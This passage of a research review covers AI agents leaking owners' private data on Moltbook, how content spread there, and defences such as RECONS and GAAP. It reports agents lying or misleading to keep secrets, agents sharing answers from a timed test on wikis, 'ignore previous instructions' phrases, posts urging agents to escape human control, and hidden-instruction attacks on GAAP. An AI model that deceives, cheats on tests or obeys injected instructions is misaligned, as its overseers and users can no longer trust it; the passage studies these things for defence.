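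After this filter, the estimate hardly changed with the usual adjustments (1.28 points), but without them it fell from 1.31 to 0.61 points and was no longer statistically significant. It isn't clear which version to trust, because one of the adjustments is for how often an agent mentions its owner, which is very similar to the outcome.

Two studies of posting times reached different conclusions about who was posting. Luo and colleagues report that posts were spread almost evenly over the day, with an entropy of 0.984 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even, and consider this a sign of automation. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found clear peaks during American and European business hours and concluded that people were running most agents interactively. They can both be right about the timing, because the entropy would still be about 0.984 if twelve hours of the day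 had almost twice as many posts as the other twelve. Timing also doesn't establish who wrote a post, since an agent may be busiest when its owner is awake only because the owner's computer is on. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which uses 61 days of data, reports the same uncertainty.

The sample is also selective. It covers about half of the agents that had posted and less than 1% of the 1.6 million registered. The sampled agents' owners all used X, and many were interested in cryptocurrency, AI or software. People who adopt an experimental agent in its first week may give it unusually wide access to their lives or care less than most about privacy.

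### Scans for contact details, keys and wallets

Other researchers searched for strings with a recognisable form, such as email addresses. This method misses private information such as a mention of an "oncology clinic", but it can find contact details and passwords, which the six categories used by Luo and colleagues don't include.

*Form Without Function* reports the largest scan, covering 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments up to March 9, 2026. The researchers also tested the strings where they could, for example by trying an API key (a password that a program uses to access a service) on the service it appeared to belong to.

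| Pattern | Matches | Different strings | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 7,944 | 1,237 | Impossible to tell |
| Password | 67 | 55 | Impossible to tell |
| Generic API key or login token | 29 | 24 | Impossible to tell |
| Private key, or key for AWS, GitHub, Google Cloud or Stripe | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| Credit card number | 204 | 159 | 0 |
| IP address | 7,395 | 806 | 321 |
| Ethereum address | 199,685 | 12,470 | 3,529 |
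| Bitcoin address | 15,288 | 230 | 34 |
| Solana address | 95,821 | 19,664 | 1,169 |

(The researchers list phone numbers among the things they searched for but give no count.)

"Confirmed" means something different for each pattern. An IP address was confirmed if a machine responded, so Google's public server at 8.8.8.8 would count. A wallet address was confirmed if it had at least one recorded transaction, which shows that the wallet exists but not that it belongs to the agent's owner. People also often publish wallet addresses to receive money. The email addresses could include company contacts and made-up examples. No keys were confirmed, but that doesn't prove they were all fake. Some were several days old when the researchers tested them, and their owners might have cancelled them by then.

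The number of matches depends heavily on the choice of search patterns. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues report 572 matches for API keys, from 101 agents, in nine days of data. *Form Without Function* reports only 26 in a collection about sixteen times as large. *Agents in the Wild* also gives a total of 25,376 "potential security issues", but this includes mentions of system prompts and phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and a single agent produced 8,118 of the matches. Such totals are a poor measure of how many owners were at risk.

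*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) appeared in May, but its data end on February 7. The researchers used software to mask personal information in 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments, and it changed 0.47% of the text fields. They warn that the software misses some personal information and masks some text that isn't personal. They also report that agents had posted API keys, passwords and seed phrases, which are lists of words that give access to a cryptocurrency wallet. There seems to be no published scan of posts from after March 9, the day before Meta announced that it was buying the site.

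### The database exposure

The best-known privacy failure on Moltbook came from a misconfigured database, not from what agents posted. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, published in early February 2026, the site's public code contained a key to its database. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts what its holder can see, but Moltbook had not set up those restrictions, so anyone who found the key could read and change the data. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of January 31, and the site closed the last gap a little over three hours later.

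The database contained 1.5 million tokens, each of which would have let an outsider take over an agent's account. It also held about 35,000 email addresses. Of these, 29,631 belonged to people who had signed up for early access to a product for developers, and the remaining addresses, a little more than 5,000, belonged to the agents' owners. These numbers should be counted separately from the much smaller ones from the scans, because the owners' addresses were in the database as a result of registration and the agents couldn't have protected them by being discreet.

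The two problems overlap in some of the 4,060 private conversations between agents that the database also held, where Wiz found OpenAI keys. Whoever wrote those messages had already disclosed the keys to another agent, and the fault then made them available to everyone else. Wiz doesn't say how many keys there were, or whether agents or people wrote the messages.

The fault also makes the research less certain, because outsiders could edit any post on the site until February 1, and most of the week that Luo and colleagues studied falls before that date. Wiz changed one post as a test. Nobody has established whether anyone else edited posts.

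### First disclosures, but no relays

No field study seems to have followed one private fact from agent to agent. Luo and colleagues had each post judged separately, and only for information about the owner of the agent that wrote it, so a second agent's post repeating Ruth's appointment should not have counted. The scans count strings without tracing where each one came from. The live data therefore show initial disclosures, but not whether other agents repeated them.

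Repeated strings don't necessarily show that agents passed on what they had read. Each email address in *Form Without Function* appears about six times on average, but one agent may have posted its own contact address repeatedly, or one owner may control several accounts. Zhang and colleagues found the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times under 136 agent names, which looks more like a coordinated campaign than agents relaying the command.

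To identify a relay, a researcher would have to show that the second agent had read the first one's post and had no other source for the fact. Moltbook's public data don't include what agents read, their private messages, what they save in memory, or what they later tell their owners. Email addresses may still be the best place to start, because they are distinctive enough to trace and a researcher could check whether the second agent had commented on the first one's post before repeating the address.

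## How content spread on Moltbook, and how much of it was the agents' doing

No one has yet traced private facts across Moltbook, but several groups have tried to follow phrases, topics and viral stories. They all have trouble explaining why two agents post the same thing, because one may have read the other, or both may have got it from their language model, instructions or owners.

### Chains rebuilt from shared phrases

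In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026), Yee and Koh searched posts made by 90,704 agents up to February 20 for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents had used. They treated the earliest post containing a phrase as the seed of a cascade and later posts containing it as adoptions. This gave them 10,323 cascades and about 8.6 million adoptions.

Cascade sizes roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 2.57, so cascades at least ten times as large were about 37 times as rare (10^1.57). The fit covers only cascades larger than 104. It implies an average size below 300, but the 8.6 million adoptions average about 830 per cascade. Size and adoptions are therefore probably different measures, perhaps one of agents and the other of posts.

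To see how adoption depends on exposure, Yee and Koh fitted this equation, where p is the chance of adopting a phrase and E is the number of exposures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4.88 + 0.328E − 0.0074E²

They conclude that adoption levels off, because the squared term is negative. But if E is a plain count, the equation gives a probability that speeds up first:

| Exposures | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|
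| 0 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 8.8% |
| 15 | 16.5% |
| 20 | 21.8% |

The curve peaks at about 22 exposures and then falls, as any equation of this form eventually must.

By contrast, when Yee and Koh analysed how quickly agents adopted phrases in 100 of the cascades, each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. This may be because agents inclined to use a phrase do so early, leaving mostly agents that never will. The audit doesn't establish whether repetition makes agents more or less likely to adopt a phrase.

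Adoption can even appear to rise with exposure when no agent reads another's posts. Suppose agents use one stock phrase in 1% of their posts and another in 0.1%, regardless of what they have read. After 1,000 posts, the first phrase has appeared about ten times and the second about once, and the next post is ten times as likely to contain the first as the second. An analysis that pools the two phrases will therefore find that adoption rises with exposure.

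Content on Moltbook can appear to have spread between agents even when it hasn't. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found "my human" or a similar phrase in 17.2% of early posts. The site's instruction file suggests that agents share something they helped their human with, so thousands of them could have picked up the phrase there without reading any posts. Scripts can also produce what looks like a cascade. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute.

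A partial check is to shuffle the dates on which agents used a phrase and see whether the real dates are more clustered than the shuffled ones. Yee and Koh don't report this test, but another group tried it on topics instead of phrases.

### An epidemic model of topics

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) tracked mentions of 47 tools and techniques among 18,350 agents during Moltbook's first 12 days. In its susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, a community becomes active when an agent there mentions a tool and susceptible again when the discussion stops.

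When an SIS epidemic reaches a steady state, R0 = 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of agents currently active. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead set f to the share that had ever mentioned a tool by the end of the period. The shares in this table are calculated from the R0 values they report.

| Type of tool or technique | Share of agents, f | R0 | More clustered in time than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
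| Dual-use, such as trading | 72% | 3.53 | Yes |
| Benign, such as GitHub | 57% | 2.33 | Yes |
| Risky, such as exploits | 21% | 1.26 | No |

These values can't show whether a topic was spreading because, as Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge, the formula gives an R0 above 1 if even one agent mentions the topic. They also conclude that the topics resist suppression, because R0 stays above 1 when they cut transmission by 70% and speed up recovery. But their numbers match a calculation that shrinks f, which can never bring R0 down to 1. Under the rule stated in their paper, R0 × (1 − cut), a 70% cut alone would reduce the benign value to 0.70 and the risky one to 0.38.

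They also fitted exponential growth curves, with an R² of 0.79 to 0.87, and found that mentions doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours. The site itself was growing at a similar pace, so almost any topic would have grown quickly in those days. Zhang and colleagues, in *Agents in the Wild*, counted 149 agents on January 30 and more than 27,000 by February 5, a doubling about every 19 hours.

The shuffled dates are the best evidence here, and they suggest that something other than chance set the timing of benign and dual-use mentions. Agents may have been reading one another, or many of them may have picked up the same product launch at once.

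### What holds attention

Attention is easier to measure than influence, because votes and comments are public. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia compared eight months of Moltbook data, up to October 6, 2026, with earlier findings about people.

| Pattern | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes on posts with ten times as many comments | About 6 times as many | About 10 times as many (Reddit) |
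| Exponent for comments per post (higher means fewer giant threads) | 2.22 | 1.7 to 1.9 (Reddit) |
| Growth in comments as a post reaches age t | Falls as t^−1.23 | Falls as about t^−1 (Twitter) |
| Longest chain of replies in a discussion | Median of 3, hardly longer in big threads | Often more than 10 (Reddit) |

(The last figure for Reddit comes from Zhang and colleagues.)

The clearest difference is in upvotes, which grow more slowly than comments as discussions get larger. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia ruled out several explanations, including downvotes and the poster's standing, but did not identify the cause. Downvotes made up only 0.31% of votes, so voting did little to push false claims down the page.

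Attention to a thread fades in about the same way as it does among people. At the fitted rate, a thread ten hours old grows, in proportion to its size, about one-seventeenth as fast as it did at one hour. A rumor therefore reaches most of its readers within hours, unless another agent posts it again. Many agents reply to the original post, but few reply to one another.

These patterns leave out a lot of activity. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia excluded 33,578 spam-flooded posts, which contained about half of the comments they had stored. Their results on depth and decay cover only posts with fewer than 100 comments, not the most viral ones. The site also shrank over the eight months, as the number of agents active each week fell more than tenfold from a peak of about 124,000.

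They also write that Moltbook has no epidemic threshold, so misinformation could persist indefinitely and reach everyone. They infer this from the theory of scale-free networks rather than measuring it. Their data show that attention is very unequal, but the theory depends on how contacts (who reads whom) are distributed, and it assumes that each contact passes the content on with the same probability.

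### Wide reach, little influence

Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents adapt to the posts they comment on. They measured how similar an agent's 20 posts before a comment, and its 20 posts afterwards, were to the post it had commented on. On average, the later posts were no more similar to it than the earlier ones. Agents also didn't visibly shift toward the kinds of posts that had earned them good vote scores.

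A longer study, *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It followed 42 submolts for 100 days. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of them and less alike in eight, but agents that stayed for at least ten weeks didn't converge. Newcomers already resembled the submolt they joined (a similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a random other submolt), and agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer. A shared vocabulary is therefore poor evidence of influence. The paper cites a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational data on a network generally can't separate influence from the tendency of similar members to gather.

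Agents also seldom commented on the posts of agents who had commented on theirs. Zhang and colleagues found that they did so in 4.1% of cases, and *The Moltbook Illusion* found 1.1%, compared with the 20% to 30% it gives as typical of human networks. The true rates may be higher, because *Let There Be Claws* (2026) treats its own measure of reciprocity as a lower bound, and *The Moltbook Illusion* had the text of only 11.6% of comments.

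Content could reach many agents quickly. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a finding by Williams and Ferdinand that nearly all active agents became connected within a day. Attention was concentrated on very few accounts. *Let There Be Claws* reports a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes and 0.601 for posts, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one account has everything. Yee and Koh classified only 77 of their 90,704 agents as hubs or "super-connectors".

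Harmful posts seemed to score especially high. Zhang and colleagues found that posts they classified as attacks, many of them calls for agents to free themselves from human control, scored an average of 309, compared with 51 for other posts. They conclude that the ranking system amplifies such content.

Much of that sixfold gap probably comes from rigged votes. The top four posts scored between 586,000 and 731,000, although only 27,269 agents appear in the data. Three of the four came from accounts that *The Moltbook Illusion* identifies as a bot farm. Another post on the site explained how to exploit a fault in the voting system and included code that sent 50 votes at once. Zhang and colleagues flagged 15,915 attacks in posts and comments. Even if all of these were posts, the top four would account for over half of the attack posts' total score, and the rest would average at most about 135.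 Attack posts also got about twice as many comments as other posts. Four posts can't explain that difference, but scripts wrote many of the site's comments.

Rigged votes can still help a post reach more agents, because agents may read a feed ranked by score. But agents that see a post may not do what it says. Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9% of responses to attack posts as compliant, 7.5% as defensive and 17.0% as philosophical discussion.

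Content can therefore reach many agents while having little influence on them. Low reciprocity is normal for a broadcaster, since an agent with 500 readers can spread a claim to all of them without answering any. A rumor also doesn't need to persuade many of its readers to spread. If 10,000 agents read it and 0.5% repeat it, there are 50 new posts, even though the rest don't change their behavior.

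The tests of adaptation could easily miss those 50. Suppose an agent's posts usually have a similarity of 0.20 to a post it comments on, and one of its next 20 posts copies that post word for word. The average similarity of those 20 posts would be 0.24. If one agent in 20 does this, the average for all agents rises by only 0.002. Li, Li and Zhou show that comments rarely change what an agent generally writes about, but they don't show whether agents repeat particular claims.

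### Who started the viral stories?

In Moltbook's first days, people shared screenshots of agents that seemed to have become conscious, invented a secret language, turned against humanity and founded a lobster religion called Crustafarianism. Some of these stories spread as posts on the site. Others spread as rumors among people, mainly that the agents had come up with all this by themselves. Elon Musk called what was happening "the very early stages of the singularity". According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

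*The Moltbook Illusion* uses posting rhythm to judge whether agents or people were behind an account. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while one that a person prompts should post less regularly. The paper measures this regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a CoV of 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same mean but a CoV of 1.44.

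Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

The test probably misses many autonomous agents. An agent may wake every four hours but post on only some visits. If it posts on each visit with probability p, its CoV is √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three quarters of its visits. Moltbook also went offline after the database exposure, for 44 hours according to Li. Unless the calculation leaves out that gap, an agent with thirty gaps of exactly four hours between posts and one of 44 hours would have a CoV of 1.34 and count as human-influenced.

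Li mainly checks the method against what happened after the shutdown, when owners had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, which Li takes as proof that people came back first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that 47.9% of accounts were regular between February 3 and 6 and gives the opposite explanation, that scheduled agents resumed before their owners did. Neither the content of the posts nor the characteristics of the owners' X accounts correlated with posting rhythm, so they don't support the method either.

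To find where the stories came from, Li looked up the first account to mention each one and compared how common each story was before and after the shutdown.

| Story | Rhythm of first account | Fall in prevalence after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious agents | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
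| "My human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret language | Unclassified | 1.6-fold |

Li concludes that people were behind the first four stories, that the site's instructions prompted "my human", and that the evidence on the secret language is mixed. No story came from a clearly autonomous account, but only 15.3% of accounts were in that category, so there is a 51% chance that four accounts picked at random would all be outside it (0.847⁴). The falls in prevalence are also weak evidence, because "my human" fell more than three of the four stories Li attributes to people, and a novelty can fade whoever started it.

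Zhang and colleagues, using data from the same period, describe the religion as emerging "organically". Public posts can't confirm either account. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because an owner could privately instruct an agent to write anything it might have written unprompted. The popular claim that agents invented these stories by themselves therefore spread without good evidence, though there is no proof that people invented them either.

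There is better evidence that a few operators produced much of the site's volume. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's main sample, nearly all on February 5. When several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li first attributes the four accounts to one operator, but later notes that their varied wording could mean there were several operators.

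### A wiki where the page was on record

The most useful data from outside Moltbook come from a few small German wikis. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found they could edit these wikis and began leaving one another questions and answers from a timed test. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the edits of 1,201 usernames in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. The record includes the full text of each page after every edit, so the researchers could reconstruct what an agent could see before it wrote.

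They looked at choices between two forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test. If ρ is the share of form A among the uses already on the page, the chance that the next agent writes A is:

P(A) = a + (1 − a − b)ρ

Here a is the chance that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and b is the chance that it writes B when it sees only A. If A is "R4", a is 0.05, b is 0.04 and 80% of the uses on the page are "R4", the next agent writes "R4" with a probability of 0.78. For names coined on the wiki, a and b added to only 0.09 on average, so agents nearly always wrote what they saw. The sum was 0.28 for habits that models already have, such as using capital letters.

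This partly solves the problem with shared phrases. Two uses on the same page matched 19 percentage points more often than two on different pages. If the agents had simply shared a language model's habits, they should have written much the same way on every page. When the page and the site's recent edits favored different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time. Some of this could come from the tasks, since agents on one page often looked up numbers on the same website and might have copied its number format, though that is less likely for a coined name.

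The wiki results also suggest why agents on Moltbook seem so hard to influence. The wiki agents copied names they could see in the recent edits, and names that had scrolled out of view had little effect. An agent on Moltbook might likewise copy a post that is still in its context but show no sign of it 20 posts later. However, an agent can copy a label without believing a claim, and De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia didn't measure whether wrong answers spread.

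Even the wiki record shows only what was available to an agent, not what it read. Moltbook's public data show even less, because the order of a feed depends on the votes at the time of a visit. Researchers can count the agents that repeated a rumor but not those that read it and ignored it, so they can't calculate the chance that a reader passes it on.

Replies don't fully solve this. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) cautions that a reply links two messages without showing what caused the second. On Moltbook, a reply may not even show that anyone read the post. Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2% of comments were exact duplicates, many of which could have come from scripts that post the same text everywhere.

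## Measures that stop private information from being passed on

Once a second agent has saved someone's private information, that person can't delete it, so most measures against leaks try to prevent the first disclosure. Developers can improve the agent's judgment about what to share, filter each message before it reaches a recipient, or track where private data has gone and where it would go next.

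### Telling the agent to keep a secret

The simplest measure is an instruction to the agent, and its effect depends heavily on the wording. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company whose employees let their personal agents divide up two tasks on Slack, a workplace chat service. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have each privately told friends that they refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, because of repeated harassment. One of them has to join Bob's task, and the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for reasons. To keep its owner away from Bob, an agent must therefore reveal the secret, refuse to explain or give a misleading reason.

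The table shows what 140 agents did at each level of instruction. The agents ran on seven open-weight models, and two agents in each run had the secret. The second column covers another private fact, that the agent's owner felt unprepared for the task without Bob.

| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed that Bob was the reason | Revealed that the owner was unprepared | Made a false claim | Misled with true facts | Misled nobody |
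|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 25% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Medium | 29% | 12% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong | 1% | 16% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

The medium instruction forbids any allusion to the owner's private messages or feelings in a shared channel, because "a colleague could learn they are disliked". The strong instruction extends this to direct messages. It adds that nobody should be able to infer the secret from an agent's reasons or from what it avoids saying, and that answers such as "personal" or "a colleague" reveal too much.

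Those examples address the way most agents gave the secret away. Under the medium instruction, few of them mentioned harassment. They typically wrote that "the pairing" was the obstacle, and since Bob was the only other person on the task, anyone could work out what that meant. Taraz and colleagues read the reasoning of 38 agents that had disclosed a secret and found that, in their last check before posting, the agents tended to look for names and incidents, not for what a reader could infer. A procedural event, such as an approaching deadline or a proposal to settle the matter with a coin flip, usually triggered the disclosure.

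The instructions to keep the secret also made agents less honest. Only about a fifth of agents given either instruction misled nobody, compared with 38% of those given no instruction. The strong instruction protected the secret much better than the medium one and reduced honesty only slightly more. Telling agents never to lie didn't help. In a test with five of the models, 28 of 100 agents made false claims when that sentence was added to the strong instruction, compared with 30 without it. Agents could have kept the secret honestly by refusing to explain, and some did, but most seem to have treated a plausible excuse as the easier option.

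The effect of secrecy on task completion is harder to determine. With the medium instruction, only 16 of 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed. But Alice and Carol wanted the same place, so one agent had to give way no matter how much either revealed, and most of these failures might well have happened without any secret.

### Why the same approach did worse on a forum

Priyanshu and colleagues found that telling models to keep quiet on a simulated forum substantially reduced leaks for only one of seven models. They attribute this to social pressure, but the two experiments differ in other ways that could explain much of the gap.

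The number of secrets may explain part of the difference between the office and forum results. The office agents had two secrets that counted, while each forum agent had about 97. Even an agent with a 99% chance of keeping each fact private, independently of the others, would leak at least one of 97 facts 62% of the time. An instruction could therefore protect each fact about equally well in both places, yet look excellent in the office and poor on the forum.

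How well an instruction works also depends on the kind of secret. The strong instruction reduced the number of agents that disclosed Alice's lack of preparation by only about a third, from 35 to 23, even though this fact came from the same private conversation as her feelings about Bob. The agents that disclosed it treated it as information about their own owner that they were free to share. The wording of the instructions probably encouraged this, because the harm they describe is a colleague finding out that someone dislikes them. Forum agents mostly leaked ordinary details such as jobs and schedules, which are more like Alice's lack of preparation than her feelings about Bob.

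The danger was also easier to see in the office, where Bob could read the channel. Forum agents write for strangers, in a place where stories about owners are normal. The models differed as well, so none of these explanations is certain. Giving the forum agents the strong instruction, with examples about jobs and calendars instead of colleagues, would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

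### Dividing the judgment among several agents

An agent may reveal information even when it recognises that the information is private. According to Ogundoyin and Ikram, *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that models correctly identified sensitive content 98% of the time but leaked it in roughly a third of interactions. One response is to separate judging what is private from writing the output. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among agents that extract the information, check it and carry out the task. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that this reduces leaks.

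For Ruth, the first agent would list the facts in her calendar entry, the second would mark those the recipient is allowed to have, and the third would write the message. If the third agent receives only the approved facts, it can't reveal the clinic through careless phrasing. The protection then depends on the second agent, which is still a language model judging a single message. Splitting the work also adds messages between agents, some of which a strict benchmark such as *AgentLeak* might count as leaks.

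### Filtering each message by its recipient

RECONS, a filter that Ogundoyin and Ikram designed for task teams, decides what information a message may pass on, instead of leaving that decision to the agent that writes it. It intercepts each message before delivery and processes it in three steps.

First, RECONS detects private values. Pattern matching and name recognition find things like phone numbers, account numbers and addresses, and a language model then looks for facts with no fixed form, such as a pending lawsuit. Second, it checks whether the recipient may see each value, using a policy that lists which agents may see which fields, and leaves permitted values unchanged. Third, it transforms the values that the recipient may not see. It encrypts an identifier into another of the same format, which someone with the key can decrypt, and replaces a name or an address with a consistent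 pseudonym. For a sensitive passage, a language model writes a vaguer version, and RECONS deletes the passage if it still reveals the secret after three attempts.

Suppose Ruth's agent sends the same message to the clinic's booking agent and to her manager's agent: "Ruth Cole (file 4821307) has an oncology appointment on Tuesday at 9:40." The policy lets the clinic see everything but the manager see only Ruth's name and the time. Blanket redaction, the alternative in the table, removes every private value it detects, whoever the recipient is.

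| Recipient | With RECONS | With blanket redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's booking agent | "Ruth Cole (file 4821307) has an oncology appointment on Tuesday at 9:40." | "XXX (file XXX) has an XXX appointment on Tuesday at 9:40." |
| Manager's agent | "Ruth Cole (file 9065512) has an appointment on Tuesday at 9:40." | "XXX (file XXX) has an XXX appointment on Tuesday at 9:40." |

Blanket redaction keeps the secret from the manager, but the clinic also sees "XXX" and can't move the appointment. RECONS gives both recipients a message they can use. If the message said that Ruth "starts her infusions on Tuesday" and the detector didn't recognise this as medical information, either filter would pass the sentence to both recipients unchanged.

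Ogundoyin and Ikram tested the filters on 405 tasks in six team layouts, with 34,884 occurrences of private values. Without a filter, recipients received 96.7% of the values they shouldn't have seen. Presidio, in the first row, is an open-source tool that removes fixed types of personal data.

| Filter | Forbidden values that got through | Permitted values that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
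| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted fields, ignoring the recipient | 29.81% | 100% |

RECONS therefore stops about as many leaks as blanket redaction but removes less of the information that agents are permitted to share. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the test contained only 303 permitted values and the difference comes mainly from 10 of the 405 tasks.

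In the last row, a fixed list of permitted fields stopped leaks almost as well as checking recipients did, and it let slightly more permitted values through. Most of the gain over blanket redaction therefore seems to come from having a policy at all, rather than from checking recipients. However, the tasks rarely included a case like Ruth's message, in which the same fact may be shared with one recipient but not another. In a separate check of the decision step alone, the fixed list let through 50 of 2,092 values that it should have stopped, and the recipient check let through none. Recipient checks should matter more in teams whose members have very different permissions.

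Detection is the larger problem, since 95.5% of the 10,116 forbidden values that got past RECONS had never been flagged. If RECONS had flagged them and handled them as well as the values it did flag, about 1.8% of forbidden values would have got through. Names and similar values got through 17.6% of the time, structured identifiers 23.3%, and facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as diagnoses and legal strategies, 55.7%. Ruth's clinic appointment is a fact of this last kind.

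It is also unclear how much work a team of agents would get done with filtering in place. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite two very different figures for how much blanket redaction lowers task success (4.7 percentage points and 30 to 65). Their own test measures whether permitted values survive filtering, not whether the team completes its task.

### Judging a disclosure by where it will go next

A message can be appropriate for its recipient but still cause a leak when the recipient passes the information on. Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, extend contextual integrity to cover such leaks. Their method, Task-Graph Contextual Integrity, uses a map of the task that shows each agent's job and who will pass work to whom. Before an agent receives a private item from memory, a language model judges every later transfer of that item on the map. It also considers what each recipient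 has already received, because facts that are harmless separately can reveal another fact when combined.

For a route with n transfers, the rule is:

J = C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ

Each C is 1 if the judge finds that transfer appropriate given what the recipient already has, and 0 otherwise. The whole disclosure is acceptable only if J is 1.

Suppose Ruth's booking agent needs the clinic's name, and will then pass the appointment to a reminder agent that writes to her whole team. Sharing the name with the booking agent is fine (C₁ = 1), but passing it to the reminder agent isn't (C₂ = 0), so J is 0. Full-Scope, the stricter of the method's two modes, withholds the name from the booking agent, which may then be unable to book. Auto-Region, the other mode, gives the booking agent the name but filters it out of anything sent on to the reminder agent.

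Wu and colleagues tested both modes on 144 invented cases. Each case had four agents, one or two of them compromised, and 30 items in memory, only seven of which were needed for the task. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge.

| Protection | Unauthorised disclosures per run | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 81.0% |
| Judge only the first recipient, with its history | 10.47 | 83.3% |
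| Judge every transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 80.7% |
| Auto-Region | 1.49 | 80.0% |
| Full-Scope | 0.62 | 77.9% |

Judging transfers in advance works much better than judging each one as it happens, even though the judge applies the same standard. One likely reason is that the advance judge sees the original item from memory, while the other has to recognise it after agents have reworded it. Full-Scope also gives the judge several chances to object. If an item's route includes three forbidden transfers and the judge overlooks each one 20% of the time, independently, it will overlook all three only 0.8% of the time.

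Those extra chances can also lead the system to block things the team needs, especially when the judge is poor. When Claude Haiku 4.5 also did the judging, correct answers fell from 81.0% without protection to 68.4% with Auto-Region and 62.2% with Full-Scope. The method also assumes that the map stays fixed during the task and that every message and memory request passes through the system. These assumptions suit a task team with fixed roles but not a forum, where nobody knows in advance who will read a post or what they will do with it.

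### Logging what goes out and what comes back

Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe GAAP in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*. GAAP runs on the owner's side and doesn't require the language model or the outside services the agent uses to be trustworthy. It also doesn't need a map of other agents' plans.

GAAP stores private values in a database under names such as "date of birth". The model receives the names but not the values, and it writes a short program that uses those names to do the task. As GAAP runs the program, it labels each private value and copies the label to anything derived from it. It also labels files and emails that the program reads. Before labelled data goes out, GAAP checks whether the owner has allowed that item to go to that recipient. If the owner hasn't decided yet, GAAP prompts them and stores the answer for next time. The company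 that runs the language model also counts as a recipient.

GAAP logs the private data an agent discloses so that it can track data the recipient may send back. Suppose Ruth's agent gives the clinic her date of birth and insurance number. A week later, it fetches a confirmation from the clinic's website and is about to forward it to her manager. Because the log shows that the clinic has both items, GAAP labels the confirmation with both and prompts Ruth to decide whether her manager may have them. GAAP can skip an item if a vetted description of the clinic's service rules out returning it. Without the log, Ruth would have to remember what the confirmation might contain.

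The labels come from the source of the data, so GAAP doesn't have to detect a secret in a finished message. An appointment from Ruth's calendar keeps its label whether the agent writes "oncology clinic" or "infusions", so GAAP avoids the missed detections that account for most of RECONS's failures.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, using hidden instructions that told the agent to send private data elsewhere. None worked against GAAP. Five of the seven worked on at least some tasks when a language model judged each tool call, and five worked against Conseca, a system in which a separate model writes the rules.

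GAAP completed up to 10% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. In two public benchmarks, it cost 2.9 times as much to run and took 188 seconds per task instead of 28. It asked the owner 1.5 questions per task on average, compared with 3.8 when it didn't store the answers. The replies in these tests were mostly automatic, so the results don't measure how carefully a busy person would read the questions. GAAP guarantees only that data doesn't leave without permission, which gives little protection to an owner who approves everything. It also doesn't protect private information that the owner types directly into a request.

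Labels may be too coarse for an agent that loads its long-term notes at the start of a session, as OpenClaw does. When GAAP lets the model itself read an item and then plan its next steps, every action in the new plan inherits the item's label, so each forum post could carry the labels of all those notes. Ruth would then have to either refuse permission, which would stop her agent from posting almost entirely, or give it and lose the labels' protection.

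### What works between strangers' agents

A company that runs every agent in a team can use all of these measures, but an owner whose agent posts on an open forum controls much less.

| Measure | What someone has to control | Use for a single owner on an open forum |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality instruction | The agent's prompt | Works as it is |
| *1-2-3 Check* | The agents that prepare the message | Works as it is |
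| RECONS | The channels it filters, and a policy that names recipients | Can filter outgoing posts, but the recipient is everyone |
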